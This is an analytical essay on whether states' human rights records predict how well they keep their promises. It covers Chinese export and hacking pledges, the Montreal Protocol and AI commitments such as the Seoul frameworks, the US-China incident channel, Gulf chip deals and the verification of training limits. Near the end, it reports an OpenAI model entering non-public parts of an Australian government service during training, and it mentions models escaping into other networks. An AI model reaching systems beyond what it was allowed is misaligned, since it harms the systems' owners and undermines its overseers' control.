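Counts of treaty violators compare states that differ in much more than their human rights records. Repressive states may also be poorer, have more enemies or have more weapons to hide. Comparing how well a single state keeps several promises avoids this problem. If a bad record meant that a government was generally unreliable, it would break its promises about equally often on every subject. If it keeps some promises much better than others, its record can't explain the difference, because the record was much the same each time.

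China is a good case to study because Freedom House has rated it "Not Free" every year since 1989, while its technology commitments have covered missiles, hacking, insulating foam and drug ingredients. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so a change of leader can't explain differences in how well it kept the last three. China may still have kept all four somewhat less well than a freer state would have, and only a comparison with other countries could show that.

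### Missile exports

China began exporting nuclear material in 1981, mainly to earn foreign currency, according to an American intelligence estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). In the 1980s and 1990s it also sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. The United States wanted it to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and their parts. Membership is voluntary, and according to the U.S. State Department, the group has no provisions for verification. China applied to join in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

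The United States imposed sanctions on China over missile sales to Pakistan in 1991 and again in 1993. It lifted them both times after little more than a year, when China agreed to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). The scope of China's commitment was unclear. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015) compares a 1996 American fact sheet, which described China as bound by both the regime's guidelines and its list of controlled items, with the State Department's later statement to Congress that China had accepted only the guidelines. A government that hasn't accepted the list can argue that a particular shipment of parts isn't covered.

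The Clinton administration did not formally determine until 2000 that Chinese organisations had sent complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan. It then waived the sanctions that American law required, in return for a clearer promise. On 21 November 2000 China pledged not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of items that would need an export licence. Less than an hour later, the State Department announced that it would again consider applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets.

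Within months of the pledge, a Chinese company had reportedly sent 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan. The United States sanctioned the company in September 2001, and the Arms Control Association described the sale as a breach of the pledge. China took almost two years to publish the list it had promised. Gordon (2002) reports in *China Issues Missile Export Controls* that the Chinese premier signed the regulations three days before a senior American official arrived in Beijing to prepare for a presidential summit.

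China tied its cooperation on nonproliferation to its wider relations with Washington. In April 2001 it warned that American arms sales to Taiwan could damage that cooperation, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001). In October 2008, after another such sale, it blocked a conference call among six governments about Iran's nuclear programme. A partner relying on this kind of promise therefore also depends on the rest of the relationship staying friendly.

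The promise still had some effect. American officials now think that the Chinese government has stopped selling complete missiles and is no longer directly involved in selling nuclear technology to weapons programmes. King's College London researchers found that many state-owned companies sanctioned by the United States in the 1990s and early 2000s later changed their behaviour, and that private companies now appear more often in reported cases. Salisbury and Jones also describe a declining role for state-owned companies. The Wisconsin Project's *Proliferation to and from China Over Four Decades* partly disagrees, arguing that state-run firms are still involved and that the government punishes offenders too lightly.

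Chinese sales of parts never stopped. In 2022 the United States raised a number of cases with Beijing, and most were still unresolved when the State Department reported on them in 2023. The department has concluded that China failed to keep its November 2000 commitment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. In April 2026 the department described entities in China as Iran's main source of equipment and technology for ballistic missiles.

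Exports of complete missiles are easier to detect than exports of parts, which helps explain why China's compliance differed between them. Only a few state-owned companies can build a complete missile, and foreign intelligence agencies have a fair chance of spotting one in Pakistan. Thousands of private firms can sell steel, gyroscopes or chemicals that also have civilian uses. But detection may not be the whole explanation, because by 2000 China was earning far more from ordinary trade and no longer needed the money from missiles.

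### Theft of trade secrets

In September 2015 Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with this kind of hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before the announcement American newspapers reported that it was preparing sanctions.

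The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. A Chinese hacker could copy the plans of a fighter aircraft for the air force without breaking it, but copying the plans of a wind turbine for a Chinese manufacturer would break it. The two break-ins may look identical to the victim, so outsiders usually have to find out who received the files to prove that the pledge was broken.

The security firm FireEye published the best-known measurement of this hacking in June 2016. It counted 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It saw more than 60 active intrusions a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But most of the fall came before the pledge, starting in mid-2014. The charges against the army officers may have contributed, and so may Xi's campaign against corruption and his reorganisation of the army, which made it harder for officers to hack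 for private clients. FireEye could also see only the networks it monitored, and more skilled hackers are harder to detect.

The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that run other companies' computer systems, which gave them a way into clients in at least a dozen countries. China denied the allegation. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of the theft of technology, so China had less to gain from restraint. It is impossible to say whether the tariffs contributed to the return of the hacking or began after it had resumed.

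### A banned gas in insulating foam

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer and warms the climate several thousand times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China reported that it had stopped in 2007, and richer members of the treaty paid China to close its factories.

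Checking whether China had stopped making CFC-11 did not require its cooperation, because instruments around the world measure how much of the gas is in the air. The amount should fall at a predictable rate once production ends. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The most likely explanation was that someone was making the gas again, probably in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using it. Some said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam.

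In a 2019 study, Matthew Rigby and colleagues next traced the emissions by comparing measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, both downwind of eastern China, with models of how the wind had carried the air. They estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This made up between 40 and 60% of the global increase. The monitoring network is too sparse to locate the rest, so other countries may have broken the ban undetected.

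China questioned whether illegal production was as large as these figures implied, but it inspected more than a thousand foam makers, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. By 2019, emissions from eastern China and worldwide had fallen back to about their levels before the increase. Two teams reported these declines in 2021, using the same kind of measurements that had exposed the breach.

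No country had imposed sanctions. Publicity and pressure from other treaty members were enough, because the Chinese government had little reason to protect a few foam makers using a forbidden chemical, and legal substitutes existed. The breach does fit the third view in one respect, because local officials either missed the illegal factories for several years or tolerated them. Local governments in the same provinces, Shandong and Hebei, had also hidden air pollution from Beijing.

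### Fentanyl and its ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed several hundred thousand Americans. Until 2019, Chinese sellers posted much of it directly to buyers in the United States. China banned each version separately, so chemists could evade the law by slightly altering the molecule. Xi promised President Trump in December 2018 that China would control all fentanyl-like drugs as a class, and it did so from May 2019. Direct shipments then fell to very low levels. Chinese companies instead sold the ingredients to Mexican gangs, which made the drug.

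Ingredients are harder to control than the finished drug. Many have legal uses, and when a government restricts one, a seller can switch to a chemical one step earlier in the recipe. Customs officers and police chemists can often work out which ingredients went into a seized batch, but not which factory supplied them.

China's cooperation has again depended on its relations with Washington. It suspended talks on drugs in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed them after Xi met President Biden in November 2023. It placed controls on three ingredients in September 2024 and on two more in July 2025. By then Trump had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, citing the fentanyl trade. He halved the tariffs after meeting Xi in South Korea in October 2025, and China soon restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America. ABC News'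 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the United States welcomed export controls on another two at a summit in Washington in September 2026.

American deaths from synthetic opioids fell by more than a third in 2024, and the fentanyl police seized became less pure, as one would expect if ingredients were scarcer. But deaths began to fall in mid-2023, more than a year before the first of these new controls took effect. Better treatment and changes in how people use drugs could also explain part of the decline. China issued the rules it promised, but there is no reliable public measure of how well it enforces them.

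### What separates the four promises

| Promise | Who could detect a breach | Who bore the harm | Pressure on China | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missile exports (1991 to 2002) | Mainly American intelligence | Neighbours of Pakistan and Iran | Sanctions, access to satellite launches | State sales of complete missiles ended, but firms kept selling parts |
| No theft of trade secrets (2015) | Victims, security firms, intelligence agencies | Foreign companies | Criminal charges, threat of sanctions | Intrusions fell from 2014 to 2016, then resumed |
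| No CFC-11 production (2010) | Scientists at foreign monitoring stations | Everyone, a little | Publicity, treaty members | Emissions rose after 2012 and fell back by 2019 |
| Controls on fentanyl and its ingredients (2019 to 2026) | Customs officers, police chemists | Mostly people in North America | Tariffs, summit bargains | Direct sales of the drug fell, and the trade moved to ingredients |

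China's human rights record can't explain this variation. Its conduct improved most on CFC-11, where foreigners could measure breaches without China's permission and the state gained almost nothing by allowing them. It went back on its trade secrets pledge, where breaches were hard to prove and stolen designs helped industries the government wanted to build up. This fits Downs and Jones's argument that a state's reliability depends on how much it values each agreement and what complying requires.

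Four cases chosen because they are well known can't prove that argument, and someone who distrusts China in general could read the same table differently. In every case the improvement followed exposure or a threat, and nobody can point to a year in which China took a hard promise seriously without outside scrutiny. If only repressive states behaved this way, their human rights records would matter a good deal. To test that, we can look at how two of the world's freest countries behaved when their own companies broke an export rule.

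### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could carve ship propellers with great precision. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. Japan and Norway belonged to CoCom, a committee through which Western governments agreed to keep military technology from communist countries. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so the companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler equipment. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. American officials later blamed them for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

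Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company that helped arrange the deal, reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about it, accepted its denial and did little more until the Americans pressed them. After the case became public in 1987, Japanese police arrested two managers, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Japan then lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing officials, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm. Norwegian police also found that companies in several other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union similar machines.

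Both governments wanted to keep their promise, since they depended on the United States for their defence and the submarines threatened them too. But a licensing system relies on what exporters write on their forms. Press accounts at the time described a few dozen Japanese officials handling some 200,000 applications a year, so the officials could check very few. Their ministry's main job was to promote industry, which also made it reluctant to investigate a large exporter.

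The legal penalty was also small. A Japanese court eventually fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, then about $15,000, for its part in a contract worth around $17 million. That fine would not have deterred a company expecting a $1 million profit, even if it were certain to be caught. American import bans and the resignations at Toshiba did far more damage, but the managers had probably not expected them.

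Even careful governments will have some breaches if they have enough exporters. Suppose a country has 1,000 companies that make restricted goods, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of making an illegal sale in a given year. The chance that none does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the country would have at least one breach in nearly two years out of three. A country with the same standards but only 100 such companies would have a breach in about one year out of ten.

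China has more manufacturers than any other country, so a long list of sanctioned Chinese firms is weak evidence about its government's intentions. The government's response once it learns of a breach is much better evidence. Japan reacted slowly, but it did prosecute the company and change the law. China's best-known case is Li Fangwei, a dealer also known as Karl Lee, whom American prosecutors charged in 2009 over trade with an Iranian military agency. He reportedly went on to earn more than $10 million selling missile-related goods to Iran (Bowen, Stewart and Salisbury, 2013). Beijing almost certainly knew about him by then. Vann Van Diepen, a former American nonproliferation official, said in 2017 that failing to stop such sales for 20 years "becomes a choice", even if the state did not direct them.

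This comparison favours Japan, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Japan's courts or its treatment of its citizens. Japan was an ally that sold a large share of its exports to the United States, and the Soviet Union was a shared enemy. China regards Iran as an oil supplier and a useful partner, and it never accepted American limits on what Iran may buy beyond the UN sanctions it voted for. Japan also needed outside pressure. Kumagai took his information to a committee in Paris, not to a Japanese newspaper or prosecutor, so the free press that the third view relies on became involved rather late.

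### Which states build export controls

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 in response to the activities of private dealers. A few months earlier, Abdul Qadeer Khan, the former head of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, had admitted selling uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments and leaves them to deal with people like Khan. Resolution 1540 requires every state to pass and enforce laws, including export and border controls, that stop private individuals and groups from acquiring or trading in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments could not avoid this obligation by staying out of a treaty, which removes one source of the selection effect.

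States still differ in how far they carry it out. *Complying by Denying* (2011), a statistical study by Douglas Stinnett, Bryan Early, Cale Horne and Johannes Karreth of why states develop export controls against proliferation, attributes much of the difference to capacity. A country needs lawyers to draft the rules, engineers to recognise controlled valves and customs officers to inspect containers, and many poor countries have few of them. This is the Chayeses' explanation of non-compliance, and it is more convincing here than for torture or nerve gas, because most states that lack export controls have no reason to want terrorists to obtain a bomb.

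In *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, Conroy (2017) tested whether the rule of law and political competition explain countries' Nuclear Threat Initiative scores for 2012 and 2014. The scores rate the security of nuclear materials from 0 to 100 and include a separate score for carrying out Resolution 1540. He used a World Bank measure of the rule of law and a measure of how freely opposition groups can compete for power, and he also included the average score in each country's region.

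| Outcome, scored from 0 to 100 | One more point on the rule-of-law scale (0 to 5) | More political competition | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of nuclear materials | 13.8 points higher | No significant difference | 52% |
| Carrying out Resolution 1540 | 9.3 points higher | No significant difference | 64% |

Conroy's result resembles what Simmons found for currency promises, where the rule of law predicted compliance and democracy did not. He borrowed parts of his design from her study, which partly explains the resemblance, but his subject was quite different. His result is some evidence that courts matter more than elections when a government has to regulate companies to keep its promises.

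Conroy's results need some caution. The wider nuclear score includes a category for each country's general risks, such as corruption and weak government, so it overlaps with the rule-of-law measure used to predict it. The Resolution 1540 score has less of this problem. Conroy also describes regional compliance as a positive influence on both outcomes, but his estimate for the wider score is negative. Most importantly, he did not control for wealth or the size of the civil service. Countries with good courts tend to be rich and well administered, so his rule-of-law measure may reflect the capacity that Stinnett and colleagues emphasise.

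Conroy's case studies raise further doubts. He chose Argentina, South Africa and Malaysia to represent low, middling and high scores for the rule of law, without considering how well they complied. Their compliance did not follow that order. On Resolution 1540, Argentina and South Africa scored well above their regional averages, while Malaysia scored 40 out of 100, against an average of about 54 for Asia and the Pacific. Excluding Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea lowers the regional average to about 47, still above Malaysia's score. He concludes that trading partners and membership of regional organisations probably influence a country more than its courts do.

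Differences in national interest are another possible explanation. Millions of containers pass through Malaysia's ports each year, and inspecting them slows trade that the country depends on, while few Malaysians feel threatened by nuclear smuggling. Argentina and South Africa had both given up their own nuclear programmes and wanted to be trusted with civilian reactors. But Singapore, which depends on its port even more than Malaysia does, scored 100, which Conroy attributes to its administrative ability. Capacity and interest both seem to matter, and neither study gives much reason to think that free elections do.

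Regime type may explain more about who sets up these arrangements. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in the 1990s and covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. In *Explaining Regime Formation*, Heim (2003) found that a shared liberal identity explained support for it fairly well among developed states but poorly among developing ones. Still, joining such an arrangement is different from enforcing it, as the Toshiba Machine case had shown.

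The scores for Resolution 1540 also measure laws and reports more than conduct. China scored 40, the same as the Philippines and Malaysia, although Chinese firms have sold missile parts for decades and the Philippines has hardly any to sell. Pakistan, where Khan had run his network, scored 80, the same as New Zealand. A government worried about smuggling can learn from such a score whether a country has the legal means to stop an illegal export, but the country's treatment of its last well-connected dealer is a better guide to whether it will use those means against another.

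## What states have promised on AI and how far it can be checked

Governments have made many promises about AI since 2023, but few are as specific as a ban on producing a particular gas. Most are not legally binding, and none has inspectors like those who check for chemical weapons. The details of what each signatory agreed to do therefore matter, because keeping a promise is evidence of reliability only if the promise could have been broken.

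### Declarations and company commitments

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 states and the European Union agreed to identify AI risks that concern them all, to build their own policies against those risks and to support international research. They set no limit on any AI system. They also said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they met in Seoul that May.

A government can hardly break such a promise, but some signatories did more about it than others. In November 2024 nine of the 28 states launched a network of public institutes that test AI models. None of the four signatories that score below 30 on Freedom House's scale (China, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) joined. But the network grew out of a statement by the United States and its partners, so their absence may reflect who the organisers wanted. In February 2025 China founded its own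 AI safety association and, at a summit in Paris, signed a joint statement on AI that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding. Sixteen companies made them in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a framework for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. In the framework, the company had to explain when it would consider a risk intolerable, how it would monitor for that point and what it would do on reaching it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not bring a risk below its own limit.

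METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with such a framework in March 2025, counting a draft from Elon Musk's xAI.

| Home of the companies | Signed | Had published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| Canada, France and South Korea | 4 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 0 |

Four of the five Chinese and Emirati companies had published nothing by the deadline, compared with four of the other fifteen. Four of the eight companies that missed the deadline therefore came from a repressive state, but only one of the twelve that met it did, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. This is slightly higher than the ratio for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the evidence is equally thin. If a company's home state made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

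The exception, the Abu Dhabi company G42, published a framework while it was trying to obtain large numbers of American chips, so it had a strong reason to look responsible in Washington. The three Chinese companies had no prospect of a comparable reward. The other companies without a framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral and Samsung, all from democracies.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and not publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its framework a promise to hold back training unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that a developer who paused alone would leave less careful ones in the lead. Anthropic announced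 the change rather than secretly breaking the promise, but people who had relied on the promise could no longer do so.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a counterpart to the Seoul commitments in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, run by a research institute under China's industry ministry, organised it. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and fund safety research. They did not promise to publish safety frameworks or to name risks that would make them stop developing or deploying a model.

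So nobody can count compliance the way METR did for Seoul. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded seven developers on their safety practices. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while DeepSeek and Zhipu each got an F. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledged that Chinese developers have less reason to publish voluntary policies because China regulates them by law. The low marks are therefore better evidence that the two companies disclose little than that they are reckless.

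### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can credibly deny agreeing to it. But they did not define human control. A president with six minutes to approve a strike that software recommended, based on a warning that software produced, would still be making the decision in a narrow sense.

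A breach would be hidden inside one of the best-guarded computer systems, and the other side would probably learn of it only from a spy. Neither government has much reason to cheat, though, because leaders who worry about rebellious generals are unlikely to hand their nuclear weapons to a machine. The United States, Britain and France had each made the same promise in 2022, so the United States, like Austria with its seabed treaty, was already doing what it promised. The statement may have had more effect on China, which had not made the promise before, but outsiders cannot tell.

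### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

On the morning of 24 September 2026, while Xi was in Washington, Trump said he expected no new guardrails on AI. He wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). American officials had by then announced plans for an incident line, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

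Afterwards, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The two sides had already held a first exchange during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House said the next would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but ABC News described China's one-page statement as light on details.

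Neither text requires any reporting. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further on 10 November, saying that either government should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. He also expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed no such topics. A week later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert, and they had announced no date for the November exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

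Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but three accounts of what they agreed differ widely.

| Source | What the leaders agreed on AI |
|---|---|
| Trump, to NBC | That "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, without discussing a definition |
| Bessent, to CNBC | That humans must take part in military decisions involving AI |
| Xinhua, for China | No agreement reported, only Xi's call to keep AI under human control and to coordinate on its risks |

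BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is the source for Trump's remark, and it also reports that he said the same day he would not allow strong regulation. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described two different promises, first that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act alone in "major military actions". A swarm of drones choosing its own targets would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no military pledge. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had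 explained how the pledge would work.

None of these accounts mentions a separate round of the dialogue or a working incident channel. Either officials met without announcing it, the promised exchange was reduced to part of the leaders' hour-long meeting, or it was delayed. If it was delayed, both governments missed the date, so a difference in their human rights records can't explain the failure. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

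The disagreement over the military pledge matters more than the missed date, because China can't break a promise it doesn't think it made. Its missile export pledges of the 1990s had the same weakness.

### Chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have given the most concrete assurances, because they wanted advanced AI chips that the United States could withhold. American companies design almost all of these chips, and American officials feared that those sold to the Gulf would end up serving China. They had worried for years about the ties between the Emirati company G42 and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings, and it signed a binding assurance agreement with Microsoft that the American and Emirati governments had helped to shape.

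During Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. In return it could build a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

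Neither government has published the detailed terms, but there are three main ways to break such an assurance. A company could ship the chips on to China, rent them over the internet to a Chinese customer, or let a Chinese agent copy the valuable models that run on them. Inspectors can catch the first by counting the chips, because serial numbers are hard to fake for long and 35,000 chips fill a few buildings that are easy to find. Renting is harder to catch, because the chips never move and a Chinese company can act through a subsidiary whose name doesn't reveal the connection. The same weakness exists outside the Gulf. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese use of chips in data centres abroad, and Bessent then said that remote access "has been curtailed".

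The Commerce Department doesn't publish the companies' reports, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 and Humain have kept their commitments. But the incentives to keep them are strong. The campus will need new chips for years, and the United States is well placed to notice cheating and can refuse the next shipment, so the Emirates stands to lose years of future benefits if it cheats. Its treatment of Ahmed Mansoor has little effect on these incentives.

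The American response may be the weak point, because Nvidia and the other American companies involved want to keep selling. In 2025 an Emirati state-backed fund made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company, and Democratic senators asked whether this had influenced the chip deals. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

The assurances also concern only leakage to China. Neither government has described any limit on how the Emirates may use the chips on their own residents. Government spyware targeted Mansoor's phone in 2016. If an Emirati ministry used American chips to find activists like him, it would break none of the promises that the two governments have made public.

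### Sorting the pledges

Human rights treaties had little effect on the worst abusers, while weapons treaties and some export promises did better. The two groups differ in how precise the promise is, who suffers from a breach, whether others can detect it, and how they respond.

| Pledge | Precision | Who a breach hurts | Whether others would see it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Very low | Nobody in particular | No | None |
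| Seoul company commitments | A dated promise to publish, with limits that companies set themselves | People everywhere | A missing document, yes; an ignored limit, rarely | Criticism |
| Chinese company commitments | Low | People in China first, then others | Rarely | Up to Chinese officials |
| Biden-Xi nuclear statement | One undefined phrase | The other state and everyone else | Almost never | None agreed |
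| US-China incident channel | No definition of an incident | The other state | Only if the incident comes out some other way | None agreed |
| Gulf chip assurances | Apparently high, but unpublished | The United States | Missing chips, yes; rented computing, partly | Refusal of more chips |

The Chinese company commitments most resemble a human rights treaty. They primarily protect the companies' own users, who have little power to enforce them, and no foreign government loses much if a chatbot mishandles a Chinese teenager's data. The people protected by the Seoul commitments also have little power to enforce them, but if a company released a model that helped someone build a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to monitor compliance that they never had with torture.

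The nuclear statement and the incident channel resemble arms control agreements because a breach could badly hurt another state. They are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the Chemical Weapons Convention because a breach could stay hidden for years. The Gulf assurances resemble the export promises China made under threat of sanctions, except that the buyer is making them rather than the seller. None of the pledges has the Chemical Weapons Convention's combination of a clear prohibition, declarations and routine inspections. A limit on AI training would come closest, but no group of states has yet agreed to one.

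### What silence means on an incident channel

Suppose the two governments did promise to report every serious AI incident. It would often be hard to tell whether they were keeping the promise, because a government with no serious incidents and one hiding all of them would both report nothing.

If an honest government has one reportable incident every two years on average, at random, it will have none in about 61% of years. A government that hides its incidents never reports any. If a partner initially considered honesty and concealment equally likely, one year without a report would raise its estimate of concealment only from 50% to 62%. Five such years in a row would raise it to 92%, because an honest government would very likely have had something to report by then.

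If the governments agreed to report only disasters that happen once in twenty years, an honest government would have nothing to report over five years in 78% of cases, and the partner's estimate after five silent years would be just 56%. A low reporting threshold therefore makes a channel much easier to check, but it also makes the promise harder to keep, because frequent reports would show a rival where a government's models and defences are weak.

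The estimate also depends on how often incidents happen, which the partner doesn't know. A country whose developers run fewer or weaker AI agents would have fewer incidents, so a long silence from Beijing could mean that China is hiding them or that it has had fewer.

A recent case suggests what a typical report might contain. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is not obvious whether this incident would count as serious, and Australia is not on the channel.

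Nuclear accidents give some idea of how openly governments report failures. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told no other country until workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive dust two days later. Within months, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. But Britain, a democracy, had also withheld information after the 1957 fire at its Windscale reactor. Harold Macmillan kept back the full inquiry report, partly because he feared it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The public saw it thirty years later, when the archives opened on schedule, whereas the Soviet accident came to light because the wind carried dust abroad.

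An AI accident inside a laboratory leaves no physical trace that other countries could detect. It might become visible if a model escaped into somebody else's network, and the government responsible would then often want to speak first. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warns that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American model accidentally began probing a Chinese power grid, American officials would have a strong reason to tell China. The channel could therefore be quite useful even between governments that don't trust each other at all, but mainly for accidents that cross the border. A government could more easily conceal incidents that stay inside a laboratory, including the early signs that a developer is losing control of a model.

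A government that had deliberately broken into a rival's network could also use the channel to claim it was an accident. The claim would be believable only if it included evidence, such as logs of what the model had done, and neither government has offered that.

### How inspectors could check a limit on AI training

Training a powerful model takes so many calculations that it requires thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity for months. Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty start with this hardware because a warehouse of chips is about as hard to hide as a missile factory, while software can be copied onto a pocket-sized drive.

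Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to limit AI training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose very strict limits because they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to destroy humanity if anyone builds it soon. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, well below what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building.

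The number 16 follows from the limit. In practice an H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so a hidden group of 16 would do about 2 × 10²³ in a year and need five years to reach the limit.

The arithmetic of cheating is easier to follow with a looser limit, such as 10²⁶ calculations, the level above which a 2023 American executive order required companies to report their training runs. At the same speed, a run of that size takes 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site needs about 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes use.

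In a chip register, makers record each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners report every resale. This is practical because few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors compare the register with what they find. If a government has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them to another site, an inspector who asks to see ten at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 are gone, 300 random checks give a 95% chance.

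But sampling cannot find a chip that was never registered. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Fewer than a quarter of those 140,000 chips would be enough for the forbidden run. China also makes its own chips, so a register would work only if Beijing opened its factories' production records. All countries would also have to account for chips they bought before the treaty.

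Inspectors at a declared data centre would have difficulty telling what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Training usually requires much more traffic between chips, so inspectors could measure or restrict the connections among them. They could also ask the operator to record its work, then rerun a random sample on machines they trust and compare the results. Companies and armed forces have reason to object to both methods, since an inspector who can see what a chip is calculating might learn trade secrets or military plans. Inspectors also can't check data centres they don't know about.

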